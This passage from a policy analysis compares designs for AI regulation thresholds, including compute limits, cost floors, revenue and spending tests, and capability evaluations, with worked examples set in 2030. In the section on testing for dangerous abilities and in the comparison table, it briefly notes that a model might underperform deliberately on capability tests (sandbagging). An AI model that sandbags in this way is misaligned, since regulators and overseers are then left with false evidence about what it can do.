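Rules can also stop developers from competing by cutting corners on safety. Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, says in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that companies feel pressure to skip safety steps when their rivals do. A shared minimum standard removes some of that pressure, and it works better if it covers every serious competitor. *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (New York State Senate, 2025), by Bores and his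 co-sponsor, argues that compliance is feasible because Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. The signatures are good evidence that companies of that size can comply, but they don't show that a ten-person developer could afford to meet the code's most demanding requirements.

Published safety frameworks especially help small developers, who can copy them. If copying halved the €360,000 that The Future Society gives for documentation and quality management, the total compliance cost for the smallest model would fall by about a fifth. A developer would still have to test its own model. Governments also learn from these frameworks. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy while letting officials check companies' claims.

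Published commitments may also make liability clearer. To judge whether a developer was careful, a court or insurer can compare what the developer did with what it promised. This would help a developer that had kept its promises, and a customer such as the accounting firm if a model it relied on caused serious harm. But it would also give developers a reason to promise less, particularly in California, where the state can fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks.

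## Can a threshold stay narrow without missing dangerous models?

Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold so that it keeps covering the same abilities, but also a reason to raise it so that it spares small developers. Heim and Koessler add that the right direction also depends on how well society has learned to protect itself.

### Which way to move the threshold

Heim and Koessler treat algorithmic progress as the upper limit on how fast a compute threshold needs to fall, because other changes can counteract it. Suppose better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given ability by a each year. Suppose also that better defences raise the level of ability that poses a given risk, so that the compute needed to reach that level with the first year's algorithms grows by a factor of s each year. The threshold should then be multiplied by s/a each year to keep covering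 the same risk.

If a is 3 and defences don't improve, so that s is 1, a threshold of 10^26 operations should fall to about 1.4 × 10^23 after six years. If s is also 3, the threshold should stay the same. If s is 4, it should rise to about 5.6 × 10^26. Estimates of a vary widely, and nobody has a good estimate of s. s could be less than 1, for instance if more people wanted to misuse AI, or if AI helped attackers more than defenders. In that case the threshold should fall faster than algorithms improve, so Heim and Koessler's upper limit holds only if the world doesn't become more vulnerable.

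Chip prices don't enter this formula. Cheaper chips let more developers afford a run of 10^26 operations, but they don't make the resulting model more or less dangerous. Regulators who raise a threshold because chips are cheaper spare small developers some work but accept more risk. Heim and Koessler suspect that the EU's legislators may have misunderstood this when they listed more efficient hardware as a reason to update the Act's threshold.

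Experience with the models a threshold covers is a better reason to raise it. A precautionary threshold covers models because they might be dangerous, so if testing shows that models of a certain size are not dangerous, the regulator can stop covering them.

### Dangerous abilities that become common

People who would lower the threshold can point to MegaSyn, an AI tool for discovering drugs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that when researchers set it to search for poisonous molecules rather than safe ones, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in less than six hours. The candidates included known agents and new compounds predicted to be at least as toxic. If anything, such a tool becomes more dangerous as it gets cheaper, because more people can get it.

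People who would raise the threshold can answer that someone with a list of molecules still has to make the substance, and that governments can monitor chemical suppliers however AI develops. They can also argue that once anyone can download a model that produces such a list, a safety duty on the next developer to train one prevents very little. Heim and Koessler cite Bernardi and colleagues, among others, for the view that society could get better at managing the risks from a given level of ability.

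Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, consider a world in which models well behind the frontier can help many people make biological weapons. They think this would justify massive spending on protecting critical infrastructure, and that defenders would probably need frontier models to do it. Governments could also restrict who may possess or use capable models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries.

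The right direction probably depends on the ability. A model that finds a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the program's maker, who can often release a fix within days. Downloadable models lag closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months, which gives software makers useful time to fix flaws but would be far too short to build vaccine factories. Before a regulator stops covering an ability, it should find out whether defenders have used the time they had and whether an attacker still faces some other difficult step. The answers may be opposite for hacking and biology, and a threshold set as a single number of operations can't reflect that.

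The number of capable developers also matters. If five companies can train a model with some dangerous ability, a government can inspect all of them, but if five thousand can, at least one will probably ignore the rule.

### Two companies in 2030

Suppose a small company trains a general model in 2030 that is about as capable as the best models of 2024, using 4 × 10^23 operations. It is harmless, and anyone can download a better one. Another small company trains a model on biological data that can help someone design a deadly pathogen but is poor at general tasks such as writing a letter. Heim and Koessler say that specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general models, so suppose this one took 4 × 10^21 operations. At 2024 prices, that run would cost about $4,000.

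A good law would exempt the first company and cover the second. Thresholds based on size or cost easily exempt the first but miss the second, because its biology model is small and cheap.

| Design | Harmless general model | Dangerous biology model | Main way to game it | Cost of running it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier-relative compute threshold | Exempt | Missed | Train just below the threshold | Low, if the leaders disclose their compute |
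| Cost floor | Exempt | Missed | Assign costs to another company | Moderate, because someone must check the accounts |
| Revenue test | Exempt | Missed | Move or delay revenue | Very low |
| Test of a company's research spending | Exempt | Missed | Split the company | Low |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Exempt after testing | Covered, if the tests find the ability | Underperform, or avoid looking | Very high |
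| Compute filter, then evaluation | Exempt | Missed, unless the filter is very low | Train just below the filter | Moderate |
| Exemption for models no more capable than cleared ones | Exempt after a comparison | Covered, if the comparison includes biology | Choose a flattering comparison | Moderate to high |
| Scheduled review or expiry | Depends on the new threshold | Depends on the new threshold | Lobby the reviewers, or delay renewal | Low |

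### Following the frontier

A frontier-relative threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would cover an estimated 14 to 16 new models a year. It would exempt the general model. Even if training runs had stopped growing at Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, which is 125 times what the general model used.

Oddly, this design lets one company exempt its rivals by training a larger model. Suppose three companies have each trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, and a fourth then uses 10^29. The threshold rises to 10^28, and the law no longer covers the other three companies, although their models are as dangerous as before. Developers also can't plan around a threshold that depends on a competitor's secret training run. A regulator could collect compute figures in confidence and announce one threshold each year. That would cost little, but companies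 could then aim just below the threshold. Heim and Koessler would still let regulators correct an automatic formula.

The design also assumes that the models with the most training compute are the most advanced. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this might stop being true as the gains from larger pre-training runs shrank and companies turned to models that reason for longer. He expected many more companies to reach the frontier by different methods. His evidence was partly press reports, which he admitted others disputed. But GPT-5 fits his argument, since it outperforms GPT-4.5 and probably used less training compute.

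A legislature could define a separate frontier for each field. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo 2025), a set of comments on that report, suggests a clause under which future updates could cover only models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase the risk of a named harm. An agency could then cover the biology model, but it could also cover the world's best weather model unless the legislature specified which domains count.

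### Cost floors and revenue tests

A cost floor like the $100 million in SB 1047's final text exempts both of the 2030 companies. As Mowshowitz warned, it would also exempt stronger models over time. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year, $100 million buys about 4.8 times as much after six years. If algorithms also improve by a factor of 3 a year, the best model a company can train for just under $100 million after six years will have about 3,500 times as much effective compute as the best one at the start.

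Appenzeller and Perault of a16z raise a different objection, that a model's cost is ambiguous when several companies share the work of training it, as they increasingly do. If one company spends $40 million on the original training and another spends $10 million on fine-tuning, the second company's model could count as having cost either $10 million or $50 million. In their most striking example, DeepSeek made a small model by distillation, training Meta's Llama on reasoning that a larger DeepSeek model had produced. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final run cost less than $1,000 but that all the research behind the two companies' models cost about $1 billion, so the choice of accounting rule could change the model's cost by a factor of a million. SB 1047 avoided much of this ambiguity by counting only the market price of compute, but a company that used distillation could then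 stay far below the bill's cost threshold.

Appenzeller and Perault would base the threshold on revenue instead. To earn a lot, a company has to deploy a model successfully, and by then it can afford lawyers and auditors. A start-up that spends heavily to catch up with the leaders wouldn't have to pay for compliance before it had customers. A revenue test also costs very little to run because companies already keep accounts, and a law can count affiliates' revenue to prevent the simplest evasion.

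Appenzeller and Perault criticise other thresholds for mistaking "math and money" for actual harm, but a revenue threshold also measures money. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion and sells nothing could train the most capable model in the world and still count as a small business. The level is also hard to choose. They consider a Colorado proposal of $5 million much too low, and suggest that legislators might borrow the $550 billion cutoff from a congressional bill on large online platforms. They also mention a Texas proposal of $100 billion, which would exempt a company with $50 billion in sales however advanced its models were.

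### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan also want the threshold to apply to companies, but they would base it on spending. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They count five to ten American companies at the frontier. Their text would probably cover the laboratory with $5 billion and no sales, and it would exempt both of the 2030 companies.

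They argue, in part, that training compute is getting harder to define. A drafter has to decide whether to count the compute used to produce artificial training data, or the compute used in a training run that failed and had to restart. If a model keeps learning after its release, all the compute used to run it might count as training compute.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers don't belong to any one model. A company could let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, or an employee could sabotage its safety systems. Hundreds of small models, none of them above a threshold, could work together on a task. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the company's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A law that regulated companies could require each one to report regularly on any major new abilities it had found in its models,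 so nobody would have to decide whether a modified model was legally a new one.

A company could try to split itself so that no part spent $1 billion. Courts and regulators have dealt with similar tricks in banking and labour law, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think that evasion would be especially obvious among so few companies. Their argument is convincing for OpenAI or Google, but a network of foreign companies that share research would be harder to spot.

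Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute thresholds, combined with other tests. They argue that the special problems of foundation models come from the models themselves, whereas the companies that make them vary considerably. The disagreement over whether to regulate models or companies is partly about which dangers the law should address. The risk of a stolen algorithm or sabotage is a good reason to regulate companies, and a stronger one than the risk that strangers will misuse a released model.

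Ball had argued in 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, that a threshold that rose with the frontier would apply only to the largest companies, which already tested their models, and would do little for safety because smaller developers would soon catch up. A law on companies that spend $1 billion has the same limits. The 2025 paper partly answers this objection by giving the law the more modest purpose of helping the government and the public learn about dangers early. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous models from small developers.

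### Testing for the danger itself

A legislature could cover any model that helps people make biological weapons or attack computer networks, whatever the model's size. In principle, this rule would classify the two 2030 companies correctly. President Biden's 2023 order included a definition of this kind, which also covered models that someone could easily modify to gain such abilities.

A model that fails a test for an ability may still have it, since a different prompt might bring it out. A developer can train a model to do badly on a known test, and a model might underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Testing whether a model can help make biological weapons is especially difficult because it requires specialists and sensitive information.

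Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such a law gives companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring heavy duties. This would be particularly harmful now, because the public depends on the developers' own research for much of what it knows about these models. A separate duty to test would reduce the problem, but it would have to apply before anyone knew whether a developer's models were dangerous, so companies with harmless models would have to pay for tests too.

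Some governments have set lower compute thresholds for biology models. Biden's order set one at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn in *Beyond FLOPs*, a US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese technology bans certain deals involving AI systems above 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if they are trained mainly on biological data. The biology model of 2030 would use 1/25 of the compute in Biden's biological threshold and 1/250 of that in the Treasury's.

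Legislators could lower the threshold to 10^21 operations, but it would then cover a great many researchers. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute thresholds suit specialised biological tools at all, because data quality matters much more and there is little evidence of how ability grows with compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that regulators would struggle to verify how much of a model's training data was biological. A developer could mix in enough ordinary text to make the biological data a minority. A duty tied to particular hazardous data, or to what a model is designed to do, would probably suit this company better than any compute threshold.

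### The defence of compute as a first filter

The better defenders of compute thresholds use compute to decide which models to test, not to measure danger. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after the veto of SB 1047, recommends that developers test every model above the threshold for dangerous abilities and that the government restrict only the models whose tests show a real risk. Heim and Koessler's first filter would work in much the same way, as would the one in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

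Their best argument is that a compute threshold spares small developers from testing. If a law dropped compute and judged every model by its abilities, every developer would need expensive tests to find out whether the law applied. Transformer expects that this would ruin many start-ups and waste thousands of evaluations on models unlikely to be dangerous. With a compute threshold, a start-up can compare its planned training run with a published number and know in advance that the law won't apply to it. This protection lasts only if someone keeps raising the threshold, as Transformer assumes.

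The cost of testing depends largely on how high the threshold is set. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts two models above 10^23 operations in 2017 and more than 200 by the time of writing. The Future Society estimates that evaluating a model of 10^24 operations costs €464,000, so testing 200 models once at that price would cost about €93 million. Its estimate for a 10^26 model is higher, but testing the 15 or so new models that appear near the frontier each year would cost about €16 million.

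Evaluating models after a compute filter can exempt harmless ones from the law, but it can't catch dangerous ones that the filter missed, such as the biology model. To address this, the EU lets the Commission designate models below the threshold, which helps if someone notices them.

Developers may also stop training just below the threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that this would leave models more prone to errors, which further training could have fixed. The effect should be small for a company that stops at 9.9 × 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, but larger for one that had planned a run of 3 × 10^26. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower than they otherwise would, because improvements after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. That would cover many more models. Transformer argues that secret training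 runs are very unlikely because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government about it, though this argument gets weaker as training gets cheaper.

Reasoning models are a more serious problem for the filter. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024 that could outperform many frontier models in coding and maths but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Arnold and Bernardo reply that when two models use the same amount of compute to answer, the one trained with more compute tends to do better. Both points can be true, because training compute may be useful for ranking models built with similar methods even if it is a poor way to compare them with models built a year or two later.

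Transformer would deal with this by counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or for answering, or by adding a performance clause like the one in earlier versions of SB 1047, which it calls "a bit of a fudge". It defends compute thresholds only as a way to notice when dangerous abilities first emerge, and leaves open whether thresholds should later rise or fall.

### Clearing a level of ability once

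American chemical law offers another approach. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies have made in the United States, and a substance that isn't on the list counts as new and needs a licence. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes how an AI law could similarly cover models that regulators don't yet understand, then stop covering them as their abilities and risks become familiar.

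This would work well for the general model. By 2030 a regulator should know a lot about 2024-level models, so the company could point to a cleared model and avoid the full duties, much as SB 1047's limited duty exemption would have allowed. The biology company's model would score far below any cleared model on general tests, so to catch it the law would have to compare models on each dangerous ability separately.

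The comparison with chemicals has a weakness. Unlike two samples of the same chemical, two models with the same test scores may behave differently, because their developers trained them on different data. A developer could also choose a comparison that made its model look ordinary, or train the model to do badly on the relevant tests. The regulator would have to maintain the list and examine at least one model at each level of ability, though later developers could use the results at little expense.

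Arnold and Bernardo describe some of the choices in designing an exemption, such as whether the developer can certify its own model or a regulator must approve it, and whether the exemption is permanent or temporary. A temporary exemption seems wiser, because someone may later find a dangerous ability in a model that the regulator cleared. Every company that relied on that model would then have to take on the full duties, possibly at short notice.

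They also suggest exempting a model that has been in use for months without materially contributing to a particular risk. This could work for harms that happen often, but a few months without harm provide very little evidence about the chance of a rare disaster.

### Review dates and a federal definition

A fixed threshold can come to cover large harmless models while missing small dangerous ones. Scheduled reviews at least require someone to check for these errors. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey of US federal agencies in which all of them said that periodic reviews had led to real improvements at least some of the time. The agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when they had a clear interval, such as every five years. Heim and Koessler want someone to examine compute thresholds at least every couple of months. That may be too often for US agencies,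 which usually have to consult the public before they change a rule. Changing a rule takes them anywhere from several months to several years.

If a threshold expired after three years unless the legislature renewed it, delay would end coverage instead of widening it. This answers the critics' fear that nobody will update the law, but opponents of any law could end it by blocking the renewal. The biology company would then become exempt along with everyone else. A milder version would raise the threshold by a set factor each year unless an agency gave reasons not to. That would keep small general-purpose developers exempt, though the agency would still need some other power to deal with the biology model.

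Under Maldonado's 2026 proposal, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would consult companies and update the definition based on the abilities that matter for catastrophic risks. The center would still face the difficulties of testing for dangerous abilities, and developers might not know before training whether the definition would cover them.

Congress would need to word the law carefully because, since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives the example of a 2010 rule in which the Department of Energy counted motors of up to three horsepower as "small electric motors". Manufacturers sued, and in 2011 a court deferred to the department. The rule would be less likely to survive today because Congress had never expressly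 told the department to define the term. An AI law could avoid that problem by clearly giving the center the power to write and change the definition. But if the law let the center change only a compute figure, the center might be unable to respond when some other measure became more important.

Maldonado hopes to identify the models that represent both "today's technological frontier and tomorrow's greatest risks", but these may be different models. She describes frontier models as a small group of highly capable general-purpose models, a definition that would exclude the biology model however dangerous it was. Congress would have to tell the center whether to cover a model like that, which is dangerous but well behind the frontier.
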